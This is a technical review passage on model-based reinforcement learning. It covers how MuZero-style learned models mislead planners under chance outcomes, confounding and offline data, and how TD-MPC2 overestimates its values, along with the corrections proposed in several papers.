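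Blending chance outcomes into one latent state causes errors when the agent can act after seeing the outcome. Suppose the agent receives a prize of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and can keep it or exchange it for 6. An agent that sees the prize first will keep the 10 and exchange the 0, earning 8 on average. The model represents both outcomes with one state, so the search must choose the same action for both. If the behaviour policy kept or exchanged prizes at random, the model predicts 5 for keeping and 6 for exchanging, and the search assigns the gamble a value of 6. The agent would then wrongly choose a certain reward of 7 over the gamble.

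### Why the squared loss prefers a single state

A model could instead represent chance by sampling its next state at random. But the usual squared value loss prefers the blend even to a perfect random model. Let v be the value of the state that really follows and v̂ the value of the state that the model samples. The two samples are independent, so the expected loss has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat v - v)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat v]-\mathbb{E}[v]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat v) + \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

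The correct random model draws 0 or 10 with equal chance. Its draw is equally likely to match the environment's, giving a loss of 0, or differ from it, giving a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 50, of which 25 comes from the model's own variance. The model with a single state worth 5 is always off by 5, so its loss is 25. Both models have the right mean, but the correct one has a higher expected loss because its draws are random.

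Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, used this decomposition to show that the loss is uncalibrated for random models. A loss is calibrated if every model that minimizes it also achieves the real goal, which here is to predict the right average value. The 0-or-10 example meets this condition because the blend also has the right average. It would violate the condition only if no state worth 5 were available.

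Suppose the correct average is 5 and the model can only choose among states worth 0, 7 and 10. It can match the average by predicting the 7 with probability 5/7 and the 0 otherwise. This gives a loss of 0 + 10 + 25 = 35, the lowest possible for any probabilities that average 5. Always predicting the 7 gives a loss of only 4 + 0 + 25 = 29, so minimising the loss produces a model that overvalues the action by 2. This error comes from the objective itself. It is not a permitted error, since a predicted value is wrong, or a fitting error, since the model has minimised its objective.

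Averaging several samples from the model before computing the loss reduces this bias but does not remove it. With four samples, the best model in the example has an average of 5.5 instead of 7. Voelcker and colleagues remove the bias by estimating the variance from two or more model samples and subtracting its contribution from the loss. This reduces the loss of the correct random model in the first example from 50 to 25, the same as the blend's. The corrected loss no longer penalises randomness, but it does not favour the real outcomes over a blend with the same average.

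### Value learning and deterministic models

MuZero's loss also trains the value function, where the independent samples cause errors that are harder to fix. Suppose the model copies the environment perfectly and samples the state worth 0. The training target comes from the state that really followed, which is worth 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so the average target for the sampled state is 5. The same is true when the model samples the state worth 10. If training used only such pairs, both states would get a value of 5. MuZero also trains values on encoded states, whose targets belong to the right state. If both kinds of training had equal weight, the values would settle at 2.5 and 7.5.

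Subtracting the variance doesn't solve this problem, because it only ensures the right average across outcomes, and a planner needs the right value for each outcome. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training only the model with the corrected loss and training the value function with a separate, standard loss.

The original MuZero avoids both problems because its model is deterministic and so has no variance to penalise. Voelcker and colleagues classify MuZero's loss as calibrated for deterministic models, even when the environment is random. An earlier paper from the same group, *λ-AC* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023), had linked the bias to random environments, but the later analysis traces it to randomness in the model.

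When outcomes are random, a deterministic model needs a latent state whose value equals the average value of the possible outcomes. Both papers prove that such a state exists if the environment's states form a connected continuum and the transitions, encoder and value function are all continuous. This average lies between the lowest and highest values of any state, and a continuous value function takes every value in between, so at least one latent state must have the average value.

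This argument requires only that the latent state have the right value. That state encodes some situation in the environment, but not necessarily one that the action can produce, and the latent state's successors may have the wrong values. The 2025 paper presents the result as a single-step guarantee, whereas MuZero's search goes on to choose actions from the predicted state. The proof also doesn't show that training would find a suitable model.

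In a random environment, a consistency loss can conflict with learning the right value. If the loss measures squared distance, its ideal prediction is the average of the encoded outcomes. Suppose the latent state is a single number z, the value function is 10z², and two equally likely outcomes are encoded as 0 and 1. The outcomes are worth 0 and 10, so the correct value is 5. The consistency loss pulls the prediction to z = 0.5, which is worth 2.5, while the value loss pulls it to about 0.71, which is worth 5. Voelcker and colleagues show that the two losses agree in general only if the value function is linear in the latent state, apart from a constant. Adding a consistency loss therefore doesn't necessarily replace the blend with a real outcome, and it may make the value less accurate.

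### Tests of the corrected loss

The 2023 paper compared MuZero's loss with IterVAML on a task in which a simulated human figure learns to run, with random noise added to its actions. IterVAML is a related loss that compares the value of the predicted next state with that of the real one, while a separate loss trains the value function. Performance fell with both losses as the noise increased, but further with MuZero's. At the highest noise level, MuZero's loss did no better than a consistency loss alone.

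The later theory doesn't seem to explain this result. The *λ-AC* paper leaves probabilistic models to future work, so its agents presumably used deterministic ones. The 2025 paper finds no such bias for deterministic models. Noisier value targets may have caused the drop instead, since MuZero's loss uses sampled rewards in its targets.

Voelcker and colleagues then tested random models more directly on 1,000 small artificial problems. Each problem had 50 states, each with 10 possible successors, and a temperature setting controlled how random the transitions were. The policy was fixed and the learner received the true rewards, so the test isolated errors in the transitions and values. The correction made no difference in nearly deterministic problems, but it gave the lowest value errors in more random ones. Without it, the MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because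 the models were highly random at the start of training. This supports the claim that the model's randomness causes the bias.

Voelcker and colleagues also trained agents on seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks but mattered less on the dog tasks. Stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. They suggest that randomness makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors, but on the humanoid tasks a deterministic model with an IterVAML-style loss did best. None of these agents used MCTS, and the tasks contained no chance events, so the results are weak evidence of how the correction would affect MuZero in a game with dice.

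### The red and blue box

Even a deterministic model with a calibrated loss can mislead a planner if the behaviour policy depended on something the model leaves out. For example, an agent can accept a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or open a box. The box is equally likely to be red or blue, and the agent sees the colour after opening it. Taking a red box gives a reward of +1, taking a blue one gives −1, and declining gives 0. The best policy after opening is to take a red box and decline a blue one, which makes opening worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the agent should accept the 0.6.

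Suppose the behaviour policy looks at the colour and takes only red boxes. In the training data, taking an opened box always earns +1 and declining it earns 0. A model that doesn't carry the colour has a single latent state for the opened box and predicts a reward of +1 for taking it. A search that picks the better action therefore values opening at 1 and chooses the box over the 0.6, which is model exploitation.

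The predicted reward is correct for every sequence in the data, so training does not correct the error. The model has learned that the boxes the agent took were good, but the search uses this as if taking a box made it good. An agent that decided to take the box before seeing its colour would earn 0 on average.

If the behaviour policy takes red boxes with probability p and blue ones with probability q, the model learns a reward for taking of

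$$\frac{p-q}{p+q}$$

| Red boxes taken | Blue boxes taken | Model's reward for taking | Policy's real average after opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

When the model is trained on data from the random policy, the search values the box at 0, which is too low, because it doesn't account for the benefit of looking. As the policy improves, the model overvalues the box more and more. An agent that learns to act well can therefore make its model less suitable for planning.

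The box example is a variant of one by Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal chance. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. They describe the problem as confounding, a statistical term for when a hidden factor influences both a supposed cause and its effect. In the box example, that factor is the colour of the box, which influences both the agent's action and its reward.

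Three different averages are involved here. Writing c for the colour and r(c, a) for the reward, they are

$$\sum_c P(c\mid \text{take})\,r(c,\text{take}) = 1$$

$$\sum_c P(c)\,r(c,\text{take}) = 0$$

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\max_a r(c,a) = 0.5$$

The model learns the reward from boxes that the behaviour policy took, rather than the reward from always taking the box. Correcting the reward for taking is not enough, because a planner needs the value of choosing after the agent sees the box's colour. The search tree therefore also has to include the chance event before the decision.

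### How much the confounding affects MuZero

MuZero is partly protected because its value network learns from the returns that followed opened boxes, so it correctly values the opened box at 0.5. The first simulation to open the box returns this value, which is below the 0.6. The false value of 1 appears only when the search goes one step deeper and tries taking the box.

If the search explores the box anyway, the average rises. Suppose it visits the opened box 20 times. The first visit returns 0.5, 17 take the box and return 1, and two decline it and return 0. The average is 17.5/20, or about 0.88, so opening now looks better than the certain 0.6. Rezende and colleagues found the same pattern in search trees for the bear task. The correct early value and the policy prior both discourage the bad branch, and the correct value loses its influence only after many simulations. MuZero also had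 less trouble when the teddy bear was the less likely outcome, because the prior then favoured running away.

Expectimax, which takes the best action at each decision and averages over outcomes at each chance event, lacks these protections. When Rezende and colleagues used it with the confounded model, it consistently chose the forest at search depths of three or more. In a separate experiment, they trained a policy entirely on experience simulated by a model. The model's training data came from an agent that acted correctly in the forest 90% of the time, so a perfectly trained model would learn a reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for hugging. The resulting policy's predicted return was above 0.6, but its actual return was lower.

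The disagreement check that Filos and colleagues proposed would probably miss this problem. In the box example, the value network values the opened box at 0.5. Unrolling the model with the behaviour policy's own action frequencies also gives 0.5, because the policy takes half of all boxes and the model predicts 1 for those. The two estimates differ only once the planner takes boxes more often than the behaviour policy did.

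### Carrying what the policy knew

Rezende and colleagues correct the model by giving it a small variable that lies between what the agent saw and what it did. In their main version, this variable is the intended action, the one the policy chooses before random exploration sometimes replaces it. The model learns how likely each intended action is and predicts what follows each combination of intended and executed actions.

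In the box example, the policy intends to take red boxes and decline blue ones. With occasional exploration, the data include all four combinations:

| Intended action | Executed action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take | Take | +1 |
| Take | Decline | 0 |
| Decline | Take | −1 |
| Decline | Decline | 0 |

The model still doesn't represent colour, but the intention now indicates it. The search tree has a chance event with two equally likely intentions, followed by a choice of action. The best choice is worth 1 after the first intention and 0 after the second, so opening has its correct value of 0.5. Exploration is essential because the data would otherwise never contain a box taken despite the policy's intention to decline it.

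The correction can only use information that influenced the policy. If the behaviour policy ignores the colour, its intended actions carry no information about it, and the model again values the box at 0. A bad policy is more useful than a random one. If it takes only blue boxes, for example, the planner can do the opposite of what the policy intended. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for a version of the bear task without the option to stay at home and computed the model that each would produce with perfect training. The corrected model's value was never lower than the behaviour policy's return, and an agent could always achieve it in the real environment. The uncorrected model's value became unrealistically high as the behaviour policy improved.

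The effect also appeared in larger tasks. In a random version of MiniPacman, Rezende and colleagues trained corrected and uncorrected models on data from the same policy, so differences in exploration could not affect the comparison. Searches with the uncorrected model earned noticeably less reward. With the corrected model, a MuZero-style search found a much better policy than the one that had collected the data. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, the researchers had the models predict the outcome of a chosen sequence of turns. The corrected model generated food about half the time, which was the correct rate, while the uncorrected model generated it too often.

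These experiments are good evidence that confounding can mislead a planner even when the model fits its data well, but weaker evidence about how much confounding matters in MuZero's usual benchmarks. In a deterministic game with no hidden information, the current observation and the sequence of actions determine every later state, so a model can in principle predict every input the policy will receive.

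### Chance outcomes in Stochastic MuZero

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which gives the model a separate step for chance. The model first applies the agent's action to reach an afterstate. In backgammon, this is the position after a player moves and before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then turns the afterstate into the next state.

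*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), Hung Guei's doctoral dissertation, describes the five functions involved. The representation and prediction functions are the same as in MuZero. A new function computes the afterstate from a latent state and an action, and another predicts the afterstate's value and the probability of each chance outcome. The dynamics function then computes the next latent state from the afterstate and a particular outcome.

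The model has to learn the possible chance outcomes from data. During training, an encoder maps the next observation to one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. During search there is no future observation to encode, so the model samples a code from its predicted probabilities. The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where MuZero's usual rule selects an action, and chance nodes, where this sampling happens.

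In the 0-or-10 example, one code could lead to the state worth 0 and another to the state worth 10, while the afterstate would be worth 5. If the agent can exchange its prize for 6, the search can exchange after the first code and keep the prize after the second, so it would correctly value the gamble at 8.

This design also appears to avoid the comparison between independent samples. When the real outcome is worth 10, the encoder produces the code for that outcome, and training compares the resulting latent state with the matching target. A correct model can then reach a loss of 0 instead of 50. However, Voelcker and colleagues list Stochastic MuZero among methods that did not adapt their loss to random models. They also note that Stochastic MuZero trains its codes with an approximate, biased gradient, which makes it hard to establish what the loss would converge to.

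The experiments tested Stochastic MuZero on Go, backgammon and 2048, in which a new tile appears in a random empty cell after each move. In Go, it matched the original MuZero. In 2048, it averaged about 510,000 points and, according to Julian Schrittwieser's post (2022) on the paper, strongly outperformed MuZero. Schrittwieser also describes its 2048 results as better than those of earlier agents that had the game's rules, while *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* calls them comparable to those of other learning methods. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the program GNUbg at its Grandmaster setting and used a far smaller search than GNUbg, which searches several million positions on average at that setting.

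The learned outcomes are one of the few parts of a MuZero-style model that can be compared with known facts about a game. In Go, the model put all its probability on a single code. In backgammon, it used 21 codes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. The training never specified either number, so the match is strong evidence that the codes capture real chance events. A stricter test would compare the probabilities, which should be 1/36 for each double and 1/18 for every other roll.

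*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* describes an earlier method that combined discrete codes with a search over both actions and outcomes. The paper reports that the method significantly outperformed a MuZero trained on fixed data in a version of chess that treated the game as stochastic. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a variant of this approach for games with known rules, which also alternates decision and chance nodes.

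Stochastic MuZero was designed to address blended outcomes, but it solves the confounding problem only if its codes carry the information that the behaviour policy used. Training encourages this to some extent. In the box example, red and blue boxes have different value and policy targets, so a code for colour would reduce the loss. But a limited set of codes may not be enough in a complex environment. Rezende and colleagues warn that clustering observations isn't guaranteed to remove confounding if the clusters lose information, and that irrelevant detail in the observations could require an unrealistically large number of clusters.

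Even if the latent state encodes colour perfectly, the model can mispredict the reward for taking a blue box if the behaviour policy never takes one. The training data would then contain no example of that action's reward, so the model could predict anything for it. If it predicted a reward of +1, the same as for taking a red box, the search would again value opening at 1. The agent would discover the mistake as soon as it took a blue box, but an agent that learns only from stored data could not correct it this way.

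## Search beyond the training data: fixed datasets and continuous control

MuZero's search errors can feed back into training because the policy prior learns from the search's visit counts, and the original Atari value target includes the search's average value estimate. If a search overrates an action, the prior learns to assign that action a higher probability, and the next search in a similar situation visits it even more.

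The earlier two-action position shows how quickly this can happen. The model rates the unfamiliar action at 0.7, although it is worth only 0.3 and the familiar one is worth 0.5. The unfamiliar action starts with a 5% prior and gets about 28% of the visits in a search of 50 simulations. If training sets the prior to exactly the visit share after each search and the model's estimate stays the same, the next three searches give the unfamiliar action 56%, 76% and 88% of the visits.

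New experience would soon lower an inflated value estimate, but an agent that learns only from stored data never gets any. Agents that interact with the environment can partly share this problem, because many also run new searches on old observations to refresh their training targets. As *EfficientTDMPC* points out, the agent never takes the actions that these searches recommend, so the errors that led to those recommendations may never be corrected by real experience.

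### Hallucinated values in Dyna and in MuZero

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, used the name Hallucinated Value Hypothesis for their claim that Dyna agents learn worse when they update the values of real states towards those of simulated ones. In a typical update, the agent takes a real state s and an action a, and the model predicts a reward r̂ and a next state ŝ′. The agent then moves its value for that action, Q(s, a), towards

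$$\hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\hat s', a')$$

If ŝ′ is unreachable, its value depends on how the network started out and how it generalises from other states.

The journal version by Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) illustrates this with Borderworld, a grid in which reaching a goal earns a reward of 1. A strip of unreachable positions surrounds the area where the agent can move. Going west lowers the agent's first coordinate by 1 almost everywhere, so a neural network is likely to predict the same beside the wall and place the agent inside the strip. If all values started high, those in the strip are still high, and the update makes walking into the wall look attractive. The agent can't enter the strip to find out that the values there are wrong.

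Their remedy is to run the model backwards. A predecessor model starts from a real state $s_t$ and predicts a state and action that could have led there, then a state and action before that. After n steps back, the agent updates the earliest simulated state towards

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{i}\,\hat r_{t-n+i+1} + \gamma^{n}\max_a Q(s_t,a)$$

The value at the end of this sum always belongs to a real state. If the model generates an impossible predecessor, that state may get a wrong value, but no real state's value is updated towards that wrong value. The error can still spread if the network generalises from the impossible state to real ones.

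In Borderworld, the multistep predecessor method worked with an imperfect model, while the three other combinations of forward or backward models with one-step or multistep updates failed. Aminmansour and colleagues found the same pattern in three classic benchmarks. These results support the hypothesis, but they note that multistep updates may also help by spreading information about rewards faster. Predecessor models are difficult to learn in one respect, because the most likely previous state depends on how the agent was behaving. The experiments avoided this problem by collecting the model's data under a fixed policy.

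MuZero has some protection that these Dyna agents lack, because it trains its value network on unrolled states. Suppose a MuZero agent walked west into the Borderworld wall and stayed in place, but g produced a latent state corresponding to a position inside the strip. The training target for that latent state would come from the agent's real position, so the value network f could learn the right value for a hallucinated state. *EfficientTDMPC* describes this effect in related agents, whose value and reward networks learn to compensate for errors in the dynamics.

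This works only for action sequences that someone carried out. A search also unrolls sequences that are not in the data, and the values at the end of them can be as arbitrary as those in the Borderworld strip. A predecessor model would not help with these sequences, because MuZero has to look forward from the current observation to choose its next action.

### MuZero Unplugged: searching without new experience

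Learning from a fixed dataset, or offline reinforcement learning, is the hardest test of this weakness. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) introduced MuZero Unplugged, which adapts MuZero to offline learning with almost no changes. The agent encodes a stored observation, searches from it with its latest networks, and trains the policy prior on the visit counts. This reprocessing supplies some of the training targets in ordinary MuZero and all of them in MuZero Unplugged. The loss does not discourage actions that are missing from the data.

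Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that the policy is safe from mismatches between the old data and the new policy, because each target comes from a search at the state it applies to. The search does start from the right state, but its values can still be wrong. They acknowledge that the reward prediction can't be learned for actions missing from the data, and they expect this to limit how much the policy can improve. An unlearned reward could also be too high, which would make the policy worse.

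The value target is safer because a search's overestimate can't enter it directly. On Atari, the target consists of five recorded rewards plus a discounted value from a target network, an older copy of the agent's network. The whole target follows the recorded actions, so the value network mostly learns how well the agent that collected the data did. In a separate test, with 99.5% of the targets coming from old data, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the value network on the search's estimate instead, and the median score fell from 126.6% to 115.3% of human performance.

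The main experiment used 46 Atari games from the RL Unplugged benchmark, with 200 million frames of recorded play per game. A score of 0% means random play, and 100% means the performance of the agent that produced the data. That agent used DQN, an older method that learns action values without a model. MuZero Unplugged reached a median score of 265.3% and did at least as well as DQN in 44 games.

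Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the training method and the way the trained agent chose its actions. The comparison included Critic Regularized Regression, which imitates only the recorded actions that a value network rates well. These are the median scores for models unrolled five steps in training:

| How the agent acts | Policy trained to imitate the data | Policy trained with Critic Regularized Regression | Policy trained on search results |
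|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 54.0% | 155.6% | 203.2% |
| Best value after one step | 159.2% | 153.0% | 239.9% |
| MCTS | 169.7% | 172.5% | 265.3% |

MCTS gave the best score in every column, and training on search results gave the best score in every row. With this much data, searching beyond the recorded actions did more good than harm. But most of the benefit did not require deep search at test time, since choosing the action with the best value after a single step already gave 239.9%.

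The results were more mixed with less data. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero Unplugged on 1% and 10% of the frames in five games and compared its scores with those of Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the values of actions outside the data. At 1%, MuZero Unplugged scored −16.2 in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, while Conservative Q-Learning scored 19.3. MuZero Unplugged also did worse in Q\*bert but far better in Asterix, Breakout and Seaquest. At 10%, it scored higher in every game except Pong.

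In nine simulated control tasks, its average score was 601.9 out of 1,000, compared with 486.8 for the best earlier method in the same table. It did badly at swinging up a pole on a cart, for which the dataset contained only 40 episodes. Its score peaked at 594.3 during training but dropped to 343.3 by the end. Two earlier methods scored over 850. Schrittwieser and colleagues blame overfitting of the model and the value function.

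### One-step lookahead instead of deep search

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, argue that deep search is the wrong tool for a fixed dataset. Predictions are reliable only near recorded situations, and each further step of a search can lead away from them. Their alternative, ROSMO, keeps MuZero's networks and its five-step training but looks only one step ahead. For each action, it computes an advantage, which is the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next latent state, minus the value of the current one. The policy target is

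$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\mathrm{adv}(s,a)\big)}{Z(s)}$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A second term in the loss raises the probability of recorded actions whose advantage is positive, which keeps the policy close to the data.

In the two-action example, this formula raises the unfamiliar action's probability from 5% to about 6% in the first round and about 10% after four rounds, compared with 28% and 88% for MuZero's search. These smaller increases depend on the scale of the rewards. If all values were ten times as large, ROSMO's target would already reach 28% in the first round, whereas MuZero's would not change because MuZero rescales its values. ROSMO has two more dependable protections. It never searches beyond the first unfamiliar step, and its second loss term pulls the policy back towards the recorded actions.

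Liu and colleagues looked for conditions in which MuZero Unplugged fails, using three small tasks: Catch, Cart Pole and MountainCar. With the full datasets, MuZero Unplugged and ROSMO performed similarly in Catch and MountainCar, but ROSMO did better in Cart Pole, with a return of 991 against 891. The gap widened as they removed data, and MuZero Unplugged performed poorly with 1% of the data left.

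Random transitions also worsen its performance. Liu and colleagues collected data in Catch while sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. The best possible return is 1.

| Chance of a random action | MuZero Unplugged | ROSMO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.98 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 0.90 ± 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.40 ± 0.42 | 0.92 ± 0.14 |

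They attribute the drop to errors that build up over a deep search. But the drop could also occur because a deterministic dynamics network has to blend the possible outcomes into one latent state, which a deep search then plans from. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

With 10% of the data, MuZero Unplugged worked best when its dynamics network had 1,024 hidden units and did much worse with fewer, while ROSMO was stable across sizes. Fitting errors probably caused the drop, since the smaller networks had the same training objective but less capacity to meet it.

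The most direct evidence against deep search came from varying the number of simulations and the depth of the tree. MuZero Unplugged failed to learn with few simulations and performed poorly with many simulations and a deep tree. Limiting the depth while keeping many simulations removed much of the problem. In Hamrick and colleagues' online experiments, by contrast, depth made little difference on most tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this contrast to the new experience an online agent collects, which can correct its wrong estimates.

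On 12 Atari games, ROSMO scored 194% and MuZero Unplugged 151%, averaged over the middle half of the results. ROSMO reached 150% in about one hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. The 151% isn't comparable with the earlier median of 265.3%, which covers 46 games. Liu and colleagues also had to write their own version of MuZero Unplugged because its code wasn't public, and they scaled it down to save computing time.

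Their version may have been at a further disadvantage. According to their equations, its value target ends with the search's average value, whereas Schrittwieser and colleagues used a target network on Atari. The search's overestimates could then have entered the value network as well as the policy. ROSMO's value target contains no search result. Because the two methods differ in their value targets and their treatment of unfamiliar actions as well as their search depth, the Atari scores alone can't show how much the depth contributed. Shallow search was not enough by itself on Ms. Pacman, where one-step lookahead without the extra loss term did worse than full ROSMO, especially with little data.

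Other work on fixed datasets has also limited what search results can affect. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which applies MuZero to recorded games of StarCraft II, reports that training can diverge if the policy and its value function learn together. One of its agents therefore learns only to imitate the recorded play and uses MCTS only when it acts, so a bad search can lead to a bad move but cannot change the policy. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes MuZero's difficulties with fixed datasets to its reliance on a single model with no estimate of uncertainty. The paper's method outperformed a MuZero variant for continuous actions, but the paper suggests that learning the model and policy at the same time may also have hurt the variant's performance.

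### Planning continuous movements with TD-MPC2

Agents that keep collecting data can also develop large errors if the actions they take differ from the actions whose values they learn. This happens in TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) introduced and tested on 104 continuous control tasks. A robot's joints can move by any amount, so a search can't list the possible actions as it does in Atari. TD-MPC2 instead samples 512 sequences of three actions, including 24 from a policy network, and unrolls its latent model along each. It then samples new sequences around the best 64 and, after six rounds in all, carries out the first action of the resulting plan.

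Each sequence gets the score

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,\hat r_h+\gamma^{H}\,Q\big(z_H,\pi(z_H)\big)$$

where H is 3, $z_H$ is the last unrolled state, π is the policy network and Q is a learned value. The learned value usually dominates this score. If an agent earned a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.99, the three predicted rewards would contribute about 3 and the final value about 97.

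Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's values with reality. At the start of an episode, they recorded the value that the agent predicted for its policy network. They then let the policy network act without the planner for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted returns. The predictions were too high in all four tasks, by these amounts:

| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
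|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, walking on slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

An error of 2,159% means that the predicted value was almost 23 times the real one. Such percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the error is divided by the real return, which is tiny when a policy network falls over immediately. But an overestimate this large leaves little doubt that the values were wrong.

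The cause, according to Lin and colleagues, is a mismatch between the planner and the policy network. The planner chooses the actions that the agent carries out, so the data contain the planner's actions. The value network, however, learns from the target

$$r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(z_{t+1},\pi(z_{t+1})\big)$$

which uses one recorded reward and then the value of the policy network's next action. The agent may never have taken that action, so nothing holds its value in check. The policy network also learns to choose actions with high values, which leads it towards the overestimates. MuZero Unplugged's Atari target avoids this because it follows the recorded actions throughout.

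Lin and colleagues illustrate the delay in correcting such errors with a graph of six states, two of which end the game. The agent overrates one of the endings. From the left-hand start, looking one step ahead finds the best route, which gives a reward of 10, so the agent never visits the overrated ending or learns its real value. From the right-hand start, the same error leads it to the worse ending. An agent that followed its values without looking ahead would have gone to the overrated ending straight away and corrected the mistake. Good planning can therefore preserve errors in the values that the planner relies on.

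The errors are not always overestimates. *Dream-MPC* (2026) had a TD-MPC2 agent, trained without its planner, evaluate the actions of a much better policy in a simulated dog-running task. The agent underestimated the returns and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. Underestimates are less likely to make a planner choose a bad action, but they can stop it from trying a good one.

### A constraint on the policy network

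The remedy in *TD-M(PC)²* is to keep the policy network close to what the planner did. Along with each action, the agent stores μ, the distribution from which the planner drew it. The policy network then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

The first term rewards high values and the second encourages some randomness. The third, which is new, penalises actions that the planner was unlikely to take. The change needs fewer than ten lines of code and leaves the planner and the losses for the dynamics, rewards and values as they were. Early in training, the penalty stays off until the values pass a threshold, because imitating a planner that hasn't yet learned anything can hold the agent back.

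With the constraint, the predicted values were much closer to the real returns in all four tasks. Average performance on the humanoid tasks more than doubled after two million steps. On seven tasks with simpler bodies, the average gain was slight, and most of it came from the dogs, which have the most joints to control. This fits the pattern in the overestimates.

On two tasks, Lin and colleagues changed the strength of the constraint by setting β to 0.05 instead of 1. They also tried a policy network that only imitated the planner and ignored the values. All three versions performed similarly, so the main benefit seems to come from evaluating familiar actions, and using the values to improve the policy network seems to add little.

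Some tasks need more than this constraint. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) makes three changes to the constrained agent. The new agent, PL-MPC, uses more recorded rewards in each value target, lowers the planner's final value when several value networks disagree, and imitates the planner more closely in episodes that went well. The table gives average returns on four of the paper's thirteen humanoid tasks.

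| Task | TD-MPC2 | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 ± 122 | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 |
| Slide | 210 ± 39 | 902 ± 24 | 910 ± 7 |
| Hurdle | 86 ± 26 | 199 ± 13 | 466 ± 200 |
| Balance (hard version) | 102 ± 17 | 98 ± 18 | 387 ± 255 |

The constraint helped a lot in the first two tasks, but the agent remained weak at hurdles and did not improve at the harder balancing task. PL-MPC improved performance at both hurdles and balancing without changing the design of the world model. However, its results vary greatly between runs, and it did worse than the constrained agent at the running task.

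### Dynamics or value network

TD-MPC2 is trained with a consistency loss weighted at 20, compared with 0.1 each for the reward and value losses. This constrains the dynamics much more than in the original MuZero. An error that MuZero's loss permits, such as the rotation in the invented cost example, would raise TD-MPC2's loss. Even with this constraint, the value estimates were far too high.

Most of the evidence suggests that the overestimates come from the value network. Lin and colleagues measured them at encoded states, before any unrolling, so the dynamics network wasn't used for those predictions. The value target doesn't use the dynamics network either, since it is computed from a recorded reward and the encoding of a real observation. An overestimate at an encoded state isn't strictly a hallucinated value, but it becomes part of one when the planner applies the same value network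 at the end of an imagined sequence.

Lin and colleagues also compared the usual three-step planning horizon with a horizon of one on the humanoid running task. The error with the longer horizon grew faster at first but then slowed, while the error with the one-step horizon kept growing almost steadily over two million steps. The agent with the longer horizon also ended up performing better. This suggests that unrolling the model was not the main cause of the error, since the longer horizon should then have led to larger errors throughout.

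The paper's theory separates the two sources of error but doesn't show which one matters more in practice. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, $\epsilon_v$ the largest error in the values and $\epsilon_p$ the planner's failure to find the best sequence. In the long run, the planner's loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^{H}}\left[C(\epsilon_m)+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\frac{\gamma^{H}(1+\gamma^{2})}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}\,\epsilon_v\right]$$

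where C grows in proportion to $\epsilon_m$. With TD-MPC2's settings and rewards between 0 and 1, C is about 294$\epsilon_m$ and the last term is about 19,200$\epsilon_v$. The value error has a much larger coefficient, but the bound is too loose to settle the matter. A model error of 0.01 alone permits a loss of about 198, although no policy can lose more than 100.

There is also evidence that the dynamics contribute. *EfficientTDMPC* trains several dynamics networks together and trains the value and reward networks on the unrolled states from all of them. Averaging the predictions over these networks made the agent learn significantly faster, which suggests that errors in a single dynamics network do harm. The consistency loss can't rule out such errors, because it applies only to recorded action sequences, while the planner compares hundreds of sequences that the agent has never carried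 out.

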